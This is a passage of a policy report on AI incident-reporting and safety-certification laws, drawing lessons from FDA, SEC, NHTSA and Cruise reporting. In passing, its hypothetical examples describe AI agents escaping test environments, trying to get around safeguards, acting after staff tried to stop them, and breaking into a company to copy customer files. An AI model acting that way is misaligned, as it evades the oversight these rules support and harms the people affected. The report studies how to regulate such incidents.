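Early mistakes could also reach Congress quickly under Moran's bill. The Secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. They would be reacting to the least reliable version of events, which is another reason to label guesses clearly.

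### Late reports of medical harm

Reports can arrive late even when the law sets a deadline. American medical device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions within 30 days of learning of them. For certain high-risk events they have five working days, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, compared the date each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date the FDA received its report. They studied 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, a summary from the journal's publisher, gives the results:

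| When the FDA received the report | Number of reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The summary also gives a total of over 1.2 million late reports, but that number seems to include the reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. Among reports with usable dates, 16 percent were late. Two thirds of those late reports arrived more than 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event, far longer than most companies should need to check the facts.

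Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Of the reports on high-risk devices, 22.4 percent were late, compared with 6.9 percent for low-risk devices.

HealthDay's *Makers Drag Feet Reporting Medical Device Side Effects* (2025) says the researchers could not tell why manufacturers' reports were late. The researchers suggested that manufacturers might be withholding information or might need time to verify events, and noted that the rules forbid lateness in either case.

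Drug companies have 15 days to report reactions that are both serious and unexpected. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015), in *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events*, found that companies missed this deadline for just under 10 percent of reports. Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA by 15-day mark* (2015) puts this at 160,383 reports out of more than 1.6 million. Reports of deaths were more likely to be late than other reports. The researchers thought companies might be spending longer verifying deaths, though the rules give companies no discretion to do so.

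If so, companies were giving up speed for accuracy in the cases where a warning was most valuable. The device data don't show the same pattern, since about 7 percent of death reports were known to be late, compared with 14 percent of malfunction reports.

Weak enforcement probably contributed to the delays. Rita Redberg, who edited the journal that published the drug study, said that no company had faced disciplinary action for missing the deadline, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*. A company that expects no penalty has little reason to report on time, especially if the report might hurt sales.

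Both studies measured whether reports were on time. Neither compared the contents of late and punctual reports, so they don't show whether the extra time made the reports more accurate.

A prompt warning can also bring out further reports. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measured the time from a patient's reaction to the FDA's receipt of a report. After the FDA issued an advisory about the antibiotic telithromycin, the median time for reactions not yet known to be linked to the drug fell from 327.5 days to 16. For varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, it fell from 173 days to 57. Part of the fall may be statistical, because the slowest reports of recent reactions might not have arrived when the researchers counted. Still, an AI regulator could probably use early reports in a similar way. If it announced that agents were escaping from a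 particular type of test environment, other developers could search their logs for the same behaviour.

### What companies disclosed about cyberattacks

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to tell investors about a material cyberattack within four business days, under Item 1.05 of a public form called the 8-K. The deadline starts when the company decides that the attack is material, so a company that is unsure may investigate first, as long as it does not delay the decision unreasonably.

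After the rule took effect in December 2023, many companies filed sooner than they had to. Debevoise (2024), a law firm, looked at the first 11 companies to file and found that nine had not expressly identified any material impact. They typically wrote that they had not yet determined whether the attack was likely to affect their finances. Investors learned of an attack but not whether it was material, even though these filings are meant for material incidents.

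The SEC responded in May 2024 with *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, in which Gerding (2024) asked companies to use a different part of the form, Item 8.01, for attacks that were immaterial or that they were still assessing. Gerding, who headed the division that reviews company filings, was worried that investors would mistake minor attacks for serious ones, or serious attacks for minor ones. A company that knew an attack was material, but not how much damage it had done, should still file under Item 1.05 and add the impact later.

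Filing habits changed quickly, according to Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025):

| | Before the statement | Afterwards, to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies filing under Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Of these, companies that named a material impact at once | 2 | 5 |
| Companies filing under Item 8.01 in 2024 | 6 | 28 |

The numbers are small, and the SEC was also writing to individual companies to ask for better disclosures. Still, these results suggest that a regulator can make its most important category of report more informative by giving companies a separate category for uncertain cases. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), citing a later Debevoise count, reports that the voluntary category, Item 8.01, has stayed popular, with 50 companies having used it by May 2026, compared with 29 for Item 1.05.

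Half of the 26 companies in the 2025 review later amended their filings. Six described the stolen data in their first filing, and nine did so only in an amendment. One company first blamed a foreign state and later said the attackers were a criminal group. Amendments added and corrected information, but investors had a wrong account in the meantime.

Some companies still file early and fill in the details later. River Financial, a bank holding company, discovered a ransomware attack around 19 June 2026 and disclosed it on 25 June, before deciding whether it was material. By 30 July it had updated the filing four times, according to a data vendor's page, *List all cybersecurity incidents in a date range*.

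Some filings are inaccurate for reasons other than a lack of time. In January 2021, before the four-day rule existed, the bank Flagstar told investors after an attack that it had "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information." The SEC alleged that Flagstar had learned a day earlier that the attackers had taken customers' names, Social Security numbers and account balances. Flagstar corrected the statement 15 days later. It paid a $3.5 million penalty in 2024 without admitting or denying the findings.

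### The 72-hour rule that has not started

The 72-hour deadlines in the AI laws and bills resemble one in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022. Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, companies in sectors such as energy, health and transport would have to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, report a ransom payment within 24 hours, and send supplemental reports as they learned more. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) gives the government's estimate that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations.

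Nobody has had to meet these deadlines yet, because they take effect only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) completes a rule it proposed in April 2024. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and then its own target of May 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). It also missed its next target, September 2026, and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported on 10 November that the review was still going on. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

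CIRCIA therefore provides no evidence on how accurate 72-hour reports are. Its history suggests that reporting deadlines can take years to come into force when they depend on detailed regulations. Moran's bill has the same weakness, because no developer would have to report until the Secretary of Commerce had issued rules specifying which models and companies it covers. The bill allows 180 days for those rules, while CISA had 42 months to issue its rule and missed the deadline.

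### Crash reports from automated vehicles

Companies that build automated vehicles already have to report failures of their AI systems by a deadline. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order to makers and operators of these vehicles. The order covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all the driving in some conditions. It also covers Level 2 driver assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human supervises.

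As first issued, the order gave a company one day to report a serious crash and ten days to send an updated report. A crash was serious if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or meant a vehicle had to be towed. Companies reported minor crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems in a monthly report.

The order leaves companies little room to argue that a crash need not be reported. They must report it if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if it switched off before the crash, and they do not have to determine whether the system caused it. The deadline starts when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. An AI law could similarly require a developer to report whenever its model was active in a system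 shortly before that system was damaged, without first working out who was to blame.

When companies must report incidents before verifying them, the data are rough. NHTSA warns that reports may be incomplete or unverified and that several companies may report the same crash. The data also depend on how readily each company learns of crashes. In the first results for driver assistance, published in June 2022, Teslas accounted for 273 of 392 crashes. Tesla had many such cars on the road, but it also received crash data from them over mobile networks, while some other manufacturers relied mostly on complaints from owners. A frontier developer with thorough monitoring could likewise look more dangerous than one that rarely checks its logs.

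NHTSA relaxed the order from June 2025, giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes and no longer requiring them to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed a tow. NHTSA presented the changes as a way to focus on critical safety information and remove unnecessary requirements. Five days gives a company time to retrieve video and talk to witnesses, so the first report should be more complete. However, NHTSA does not seem to have compared the accuracy of one-day and five-day reports in any published work.

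#### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because the company had submitted many crash reports several months or more after the crashes. Most of these crashes were serious enough that Tesla should have reported them within one or five days of receiving notice. Some of the reports arrived in a single batch and others came in gradually. Tesla said the delay was caused by a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA set out to check that explanation, whether Tesla still had crashes to report, and whether the reports it had sent were complete.

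If the explanation is right, a shorter deadline would have made no difference, because the data was not reaching the people who file reports. Tesla might even argue that it had not received notice until the fault was fixed. NHTSA could see the delays by comparing the crash dates with the dates it received the reports.

#### Cruise's incomplete reports

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, reported a crash on time but left out the most important fact, that its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise vehicle, which also hit her. The Cruise vehicle stopped, then dragged her as it tried to pull over.

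Cruise sent NHTSA its one-day report on 3 October. The report described the collision but not the dragging, and the ten-day report also left it out. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise met regulators on the morning of 3 October. Cruise's staff planned to play the full video in several meetings and let officials see for themselves what had happened. Poor internet connections interrupted the video, and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud.

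California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing both safety concerns and the company's misrepresentation of its technology's safety. Other penalties followed:

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million, with closer supervision |
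| Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine, under an agreement to defer prosecution |

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that the evidence established intent to deceive. But in the November agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

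The one-day deadline can't explain the omission, because Cruise had the video before it filed the first report and had nine more days to correct that report. Staged reporting lets a company correct its first report as it learns more, but it doesn't make the company disclose something it would rather leave out.

NHTSA might have got the truth by asking a narrower question. Its form let companies describe a crash in their own words, and Cruise's description left out what the vehicle did after the collision. If NHTSA had asked "Did the vehicle move after the collision?", Cruise would have had to answer truthfully, lie or leave an obvious blank. Regulators could similarly ask AI developers whether the model took any further action after staff first tried to stop it. They could also require companies to attach raw evidence, such as the full video or the model's logs, so that officials don't depend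 on the company's summary.

Another safeguard is a second source of information. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine industries and found that reports from different people often fill in one another's gaps. In the American database they cite of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air-traffic staff submitted only 7 percent of the reports but added details to another 7 percent that someone else had reported. For AI incidents, the second source might be the company whose servers an agent attacked, or a cloud provider with its own records of what the agent did.

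### When fines produce too many reports

Raising the penalties for late and missing reports can backfire, as the economist Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, a 2007 International Monetary Fund paper on money laundering. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the government, and they can be fined for failing to report one that turns out to be criminal. If the fine is very high, banks report transactions that they hardly suspect.

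A simplified version of the choice works for AI incidents too. A company that cares only about cost reports an event when

p > c / (q × F)

where p is the probability that officials would consider the event reportable, c is the cost of reporting it, q is the chance that officials would discover an unreported incident, and F is the fine. As F rises, the company reports events with a smaller and smaller chance of counting.

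Suppose a report costs a developer $60,000 in staff time and officials discover one unreported incident in ten. With a fine of $1 million, the maximum for a first violation under the state laws, the developer would report only events that have more than a 60 percent chance of counting as incidents, so many real incidents would go unreported. Moran's bill allows fines of up to $2 million a day. The fine for an incident that went unreported for 30 days could reach $60 million, and the developer would then report anything with more than a 1 percent chance of counting. The actual fine would often be lower, because the Secretary would have to consider how serious the violation was and whether the developer had tried to comply.

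Extra reports do harm because investigators can't look into all of them. A bank usually knows its customers better than the police do, so when it reports one transaction in 100,000, it tells them where to look. If it reports every transaction, the police have to search for the suspicious ones themselves, as if the bank had reported nothing. The bank also has less reason to study its customers, because it will report their transactions whatever it finds.

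Takáts argued that the American experience fit his model. Fines and reports both increased in the early 2000s, but prosecutions for money laundering fell. Other changes could explain the fall in prosecutions, such as prosecutors focusing on terrorism after 2001. He proposed lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report, so that they would not file the least suspicious ones.

Frontier AI involves far fewer companies than banking. American financial institutions file more than four million suspicious-activity reports a year. If a dozen frontier developers each filed one incident report every working day, the total would be about 3,000 a year. Ten officials could read them all if each read a little over one a day, and they could phone the developer about anything unclear. With so few companies, officials would also soon notice if one was sending worthless reports, and could tell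 it to stop.

But the number of reports also depends on how often models misbehave and how broadly the law defines an incident. Moran's bill covers any behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to get around safeguards or obtain unauthorised access to tools. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 100 million tasks a day and one task in a million involves such behaviour. That developer would have 100 events to report every day, and twelve such developers would have about 438,000 a year. Officials would then receive too many reports to handle, even though there are few developers.

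Sorting reports by seriousness is a more promising remedy than charging a fee for each one. A fee would have to be very large to influence companies this rich, and it might discourage the reports that officials most need. Drug regulators in the United States, Canada, Japan and China already sort reports this way, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*. Companies report serious unexpected reactions individually within 15 days and put non-serious ones in periodic summaries. An AI developer could similarly report an escape from a test environment within 72 hours and summarize failed attempts to open a forbidden file in a quarterly table, with their number and a few typical examples.

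The developer could also rank the events in each summary by how much they worry its safety staff. This would preserve the judgment that is lost when a bank reports everything, and would show officials which events to read first. Officials could check the ranking by examining a random sample of the lower-ranked events.

The state laws are more likely to produce too few reports than too many. None of the four incidents from 2026 described earlier clearly met their definition, so even a very high fine for failing to report would probably not have produced a report. Moran's bill carries a greater risk of too many reports because it combines a broad definition with heavy daily fines. But it also tells the Secretary to minimise "unnecessary ambiguity, duplication, and undue reporting burden", which would allow the Commerce Department to move minor events into summaries before the first deadline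 applied.

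## Keeping a safety statement true when the model changes

A developer's published safety statement can become outdated even when there is no incident to report. Suppose a company announces on release day that its new model cannot run code, then three months later gives customers a version that can. The original statement was honest and nothing has gone wrong, but anyone who relies on it now is mistaken about the product.

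### How a true statement becomes false

Whether a statement about a model is true depends on more than the model's weights. The table gives an invented example of each main way such a statement can stop being true.

| What changes | Statement on release day | Later development |
|---|---|---|
| Training | "The model scores 38 percent on our biology test." | Further training on scientific papers raises the score to 45 percent |
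| Tools | "The model cannot run code." | The company connects it to a programming tool |
| Safeguards | "Our filter stops 97 percent of prohibited requests." | The company loosens the filter because it was also blocking students |
| Access | "Only 200 vetted laboratories can use the model." | The company opens it to the public |
| Knowledge | "The model cannot plan this experiment." | A researcher finds a way of asking that gets a working plan |

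A developer controls changes to training, tools, safeguards and access, so it can prepare a new statement before making a change. But it cannot predict when someone will discover an unknown ability in an unchanged model. Such a discovery means the old statement was wrong from the start, although nobody knew.

Evidence about dangerous abilities also goes out of date quickly. Explaining a change to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so those tests no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

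Dating a statement protects the signer more than the reader. "On 1 March the model scored 38 percent" remains true even if the version customers use in September scores 60 percent. To keep readers informed, a law has to require the developer to issue a new statement.

### Notice, report and correction

A law can require a developer to give notice before a change, report the change afterwards, or correct an earlier statement. Notice before a change lets officials and customers prepare for it or object. A report afterwards gives them a record but no chance to prevent harm. A duty to correct depends on what the developer has learned, so it applies even if the developer has changed nothing.

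American securities law shows why a legislature should spell out a duty to update. Courts generally expect a company to correct a statement that it later discovers was false when made, but many don't require it to update a statement that was true then and has since become outdated. In *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories* (2001), the drug company Abbott had filed its annual report on 9 March 1999. Eight days later, the FDA sent it a letter threatening serious consequences for quality problems. A federal appeals court held that the letter could not make the earlier report false, because securities law relies on periodic reports rather than continuous disclosure.

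Abbott's shareholders could expect a new report each quarter, but the state AI laws require no regular public update on a particular model. The next public statement about a model's risks may come only when the developer modifies or replaces it.

### What the existing rules require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A system card, the technical document many developers already publish with a model, can serve as the report. Illinois has the same rule, according to the National Law Review, and so does the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill. Because developers can wait until release to publish, none of the three guarantees officials advance warning.

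An early draft of SB 53 would have let developers reuse a previous answer if the reasoning behind it had not materially changed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted section on transparency reports does not mention reuse, but it does not stop a developer from copying a passage that is still accurate.

The duty applies only when a developer makes the model available to third parties. If a company gives its own staff a more dangerous version, the regulator may first read about it in the next quarterly summary of risks from internal use. The FRONTIER Act would also let a developer delay publishing the report when it releases a model confidentially for security reasons, as long as the Under Secretary has the report by the time of release.

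Changes to a frontier AI framework follow a slower schedule. In California and Illinois, a large developer that makes a material change must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore raise its threshold for biological risk on 1 May, release a model under the new threshold on 2 May, and publish the change and its justification on 31 May. The FRONTIER Act also allows 30 days for the justification. It requires the developer to publish the updated framework but sets no separate deadline.

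The state laws impose no general duty to correct an earlier safety statement. Suppose a developer finds in May that a model it released in March can do something that its transparency report ruled out. The developer owes no new report because it has not modified the model, and the discovery is not a critical safety incident. If an executive repeated the claim in June, the ban on false statements would probably apply, because she could no longer reasonably believe it. It is less clear that the company "makes" a false statement by leaving the March report on its website. The company therefore has a reason to stop discussing the subject but no clear duty to disclose what it found.

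#### Seven days under the FRONTIER Act

Section 5(i) of the FRONTIER Act would create a duty to correct, but it would fall on the independent verification organisation that assesses a very large developer. The organisation would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer after determining any of the following:

- its earlier finding that the developer controls catastrophic risk acceptably is no longer valid;
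- the remedies it recommended would no longer be enough;
- something the developer told the Under Secretary in a post-assessment report is no longer accurate, or has become materially misleading.

New information, an unexpected ability or a material change to the model could each lead to a supplemental report. The developer would then have seven days to tell the organisation what it will do, and the organisation would have another seven to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. Both documents must reach the Under Secretary within 21 days after the developer receives the supplemental report. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model.

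This procedure has some gaps. The seven-day deadline runs from the organisation's determination, so it doesn't limit how long the organisation can take to reach one. The developer must answer the organisation's requests for information, but section 5 doesn't require it to volunteer a surprising result. The procedure doesn't expressly cover statements in the public transparency report, although a false one might undermine the organisation's earlier finding and so lead to a supplemental report.

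The public might also miss the correction. The bill requires developers to publish a redacted copy of each regular assessment, but not of supplemental reports. A developer could therefore keep a favourable assessment on its website after telling the government that the assessment no longer held.

#### Updates under the EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice imposes the broadest duty to update. Signatories write a model report for the EU's AI Office explaining why they consider the model's systemic risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined that explanation. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for the model's answers, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near-miss, and better methods of testing.

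If the developer changes the model, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before the changed model reaches the market. If it discovers a problem, it has a "reasonable" time after becoming aware of it to do the same. In either case, the developer must get the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, with a log of what changed and why. It must also give the AI Office any changes to its framework within five business days.

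The Code also requires developers to send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities, tendencies and tools are unchanged, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. This helps catch small changes that each seem too minor to report.

| Text | Model changes | Framework changes | Earlier statement no longer holds |
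|---|---|---|---|
| California and Illinois | New public report by release, if the change is substantial | New version and justification within 30 days | No general duty |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | New public report by release, if the change is substantial | Justification within 30 days | Assessor of a very large developer reports within seven days |
| EU Code of Practice | Updated report before release, if the change undermines the risk assessment | AI Office receives it within five business days | Update within a reasonable time |

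### Who decides what counts as substantial

SB 53 leaves the meaning of "substantially modified" to the developer. A large developer's framework must describe how the company decides whether a change is big enough to need a new report, and the company must follow that description. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may never learn what test they use.

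There is a fair argument for letting the developer set the test for when a changed model needs a new report. The developer knows its model best, and a technical definition written in 2025 might make little sense by 2027. Anthropic took a similar position in its proposal for a federal law, which would require developers to update system cards for substantially modified models without prescribing particular technical methods. But the developer also bears the cost of every new report, and a vague test such as "we consider all relevant factors" would let it avoid most of them.

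The FRONTIER Act would let the government partly decide which changes count. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to issue criteria for substantial changes to models and material changes to frameworks. After a substantial change, the Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment of a very large developer.

The bill's definition of a substantial modification would make those criteria hard to write. It describes a significant change in how a developer *deploys* a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, "that necessitates for such model an assessment of catastrophic risk". Retraining a model may change its abilities without changing how the developer deploys it, so the Under Secretary would have to treat the retrained version as a new model or read the definition more broadly than it is written. The assessment condition is also circular, because a developer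 that sees no need to assess a change can conclude that the change is not substantial, when an assessment might have shown that it was.

Even a precise reporting rule can miss a large change if it compares each update only with the version just before it. Suppose a model scored 38 percent on a biology test at release, the developer's threshold is 50, and the law requires a new report when an update raises the score by five points. The developer releases five updates, each worth 2.5 points. The score reaches 50.5, but no single update was large enough to require a report. If the law instead compared each version with the last one the developer reported on, the second update, at 43, would require a new report. The FDA already advises makers of medical devices to compare a modified device with the version it last cleared, so that small changes are counted together.

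### Approving changes in advance

If every update required a new filing, the officer who certifies them would soon stop reading what they sign, because a developer might adjust its filters several times a week. The FDA faced a similar difficulty with medical software that its makers retrain as they collect more data. Ordinarily, the maker of a cleared device has to submit it again before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For software that improves every few months, that could mean almost continuous review.

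Congress provided an alternative in December 2022. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new submission. FDA guidance from December 2024 asks for three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol that gives the data, the method of retraining, the tests and the scores that the new version must reach;
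- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact.

For example, a company might sell software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining on images from a new brand of scanner if the new version finds at least 92 percent of strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than the old one. The company can release a version that meets both conditions and record the result, but the plan doesn't allow it to release one that finds only 90 percent of strokes. Software that looks for tumours would need a new application however well it performed, because the plan doesn't cover that use.

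A frontier developer could file a similar plan with its certification. The plan might list routine changes to filters, state the test each must pass, and have the developer report them together every quarter. Only significant changes would then require a new certification, and the developer would have to define those before it knew which would be inconvenient.

The comparison has limits. The FDA reviews both the device and the plan before anyone can sell the product, whereas under SB 53 the developer writes its own test for substantial changes and no official has to approve it. Medical software also has a narrow purpose, so a fixed set of scans can show whether it still works. A general-purpose model might pass every test in its plan and still have gained a dangerous ability that none of them measures. A plan would therefore suit a small retraining or a change to a filter better than adding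 new tools or releasing the model's weights.

### Anthropic's new safety policy

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows how the rules for frameworks work in practice. The first version, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

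Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says Anthropic cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone, because a careful developer that stopped would let less careful ones set the pace of development. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its competitors have strong safety measures.

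The new version also requires Anthropic to publish safety goals, which the company describes as targets and not hard commitments, and a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must discuss how that model changes the analysis. If it decides that a model used only by its staff poses significant extra risks, it has 30 days to do the same. Changes to safeguards can generally wait for the next Risk Report, so under version 3.0 the public might not hear for months that the company had weakened one.

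Anthropic published the policy and its reasons on 24 February, the day it took effect. If the policy had been the company's framework under SB 53, the rewrite would surely have counted as a material modification. The new text and justification would have been due by 26 March, so Anthropic would have met the deadline 30 days early. SB 53 does not require a good justification or anyone's consent, so it would not have stopped the company from dropping the commitment.

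But SB 53 probably does not regulate this policy. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for that law on 19 December 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports. A footnote in version 3.0 of the policy says that it uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense and that separate compliance documents address the statutory definition. On that reading, the 30-day rule applied only if Anthropic also made a material change to that framework.

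A company can therefore keep its most ambitious promises in a voluntary document and withdraw them without having to explain why to the state. A legislature could close this gap by treating every published safety policy as part of the framework. But developers can be fined for breaking their frameworks, so they might respond by promising less.

SB 53's ban on false statements covers any claim about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including claims in a voluntary policy. If Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment privately and kept advertising it, the state could have argued that the company was misleading the public. Anthropic avoided that problem by announcing the change.

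Anthropic's version log (2026) records three later updates to the policy by 26 May, each with a marked-up copy showing the changes. A fourth followed on 8 July. The May update revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic explained in the log with one clause, "to better track the threat model of concern". A similarly brief explanation might satisfy SB 53 if a developer changed a threshold in its compliance framework, because the law doesn't specify how detailed a justification must be.

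### A certification for one model, and three changes

The illustrative draft below combines a sworn statement of facts with a promise to keep the statement up to date. The company, the model and the figures are invented, and no current law prescribes such a form.

In this illustration, the chief executive of Example AI certifies Model K, version 1.0, under penalty of perjury, as of noon on 1 March 2028. The certification applies to the version identified in Annex A, with the settings listed there. It states that the company ran the twelve tests in Annex B on this version between 1 and 18 February, and the annex gives the result of every run. The highest score on the biology test, with safeguards off, was 38 percent, and the threshold in the company's framework is 50 percent. A filter screens all requests for help with biological weapons, and in the latest test it stopped 970 of 1,000 such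 requests. The model can search the web but cannot run code or operate other software. Customers use it through the company's servers, and nobody outside the company has its weights. The chief executive also states that he or she asked the head of every testing team in writing whether the certification omits any result or concern, and Annex C contains their replies. In a separate undertaking that is not part of the sworn statement, Example AI commits to filing a new certification at least five working days before releasing any change that would make this one inaccurate, unless Annex D permits the change. If the company learns facts suggesting that a statement was wrong when signed, or no longer describes the model in use, it will notify the regulator within seven days and file a corrected certification within 30.

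The oath does not cover the undertaking because a promise about the future is neither true nor false on the day of signing, and the chief executive may have left by the time it matters. The law could make the company pay a civil penalty for breaking the undertaking.

Annex D, a small change control plan, lets the company adjust the filter if the new version blocks at least 960 of 1,000 newly written requests, and retrain the model if its biology score stays below 43. The company must list these changes every quarter.

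Biology students complain that the company's safeguard filter blocks their coursework, so the company plans to release a looser one on 12 April. In testing, the new filter stops 940 of 1,000 prohibited requests, or 94 percent. The current filter stops 97 percent, so the new one would let through twice as many. The new filter's result is below the limit in Annex D, so the company must submit a new certification by 5 April. If the filter had stopped 965, the company could have released it at once and put it in the quarterly list.

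The company plans to give the model a tool for running code on 14 June, which would make paragraph 4 false. It repeats the tests with the tool switched on, and the biology score rises to 47 percent. That is still below the threshold of 50 percent, but Annex D does not cover new tools, so the company has to file a new certification with the new score by 7 June.

On 2 August an outside researcher shows the company a better way of questioning the model. With this method, the same version scores 56 percent, above the threshold. The June certification is still literally true because it reported what the company's tests had found, so the chief executive has not committed perjury. But the certification no longer describes what the model can do. The company must notify the regulator by 9 August and file a corrected certification by 1 September, which gives it time to repeat the test.

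The table shows what the existing texts would require for the same events, assuming Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act, all its rules were in force, and Example AI was a very large developer.

| Event | Illustrative certification | California and Illinois | FRONTIER Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser filter, 12 April | New certification by 5 April | New report by 12 April, if the company's own test treats the change as substantial | New report by 12 April, if the federal criteria cover it | Updated report before release, if the change undermines the risk assessment |
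| Code tool, 14 June | New certification by 7 June | Probably a new report by 14 June | Probably a new report by 14 June | Updated report before release |
| Higher score, 2 August | Notice by 9 August, corrected certification by 1 September | No filing | Assessor's report within seven days of its determination | Updated report within a reasonable time |

In California and Illinois, the company might still have to act on the August result. Its framework should describe what the company does when a model crosses a threshold, and the company can be fined for not following it. It might have to strengthen the filter, and if it considered that a substantial modification, it would have to produce a new report. But it would not have to announce the result.

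Under the FRONTIER Act, the timing would depend on the independent verification organisation. If it determined on 21 August that its earlier finding was no longer valid, its supplemental report would be due on 28 August. The company's plan and the organisation's opinion of it could reach the Under Secretary as late as 18 September, almost seven weeks after the researcher's discovery. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act could require a report sooner. If its seven-day deadline for dangerous test results applied, the company itself would have to report by 9 August.

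## Whether a report can be used against the company that files it

A developer that reports an alarming test result or an escaped agent creates evidence that others could use against it. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report shows what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is much the same information a plaintiff or prosecutor needs. Some legislators would therefore add a use restriction, a rule that limits how others may use a report against the company that filed it. They hope companies will then report more readily and leave less out.

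### The cost of reporting and the cost of silence

Suppose a developer's AI agents break into a small software company during a test and copy its customer files without the company noticing. If the developer reports the break-in, it will spend $2 million on the investigation. It also expects to pay $8 million in settlements and fines, because the report makes it easy to prove what happened. If it stays silent, there is a 20 percent chance that someone else will reveal the break-in. The developer would then lose $30 million, since customers and courts would also hold the cover-up against it.

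A developer that cares only about money reports when

R < q × L

where R is the cost of reporting, q is the chance that someone else reveals the event, and L is the loss if they do. The table shows how different rules would change its decision.

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $10 million | 20% of $30 million = $6 million | Silence |
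| Use restriction that cuts expected settlements and fines to $3 million | $5 million | $6 million | Report |
| $1 million fine for silence | $10 million | 20% of $31 million = $6.2 million | Silence |
| $25 million fine for silence | $10 million | 20% of $55 million = $11 million | Report |
| Whistleblower protection that doubles the chance of exposure | $10 million | 40% of $30 million = $12 million | Report |

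The fine would have to exceed $20 million to change this developer's decision, but the state laws cap fines for a first violation at $1 million. The daily fines in Rep. Moran's bill could exceed $20 million on the eleventh day without a report.

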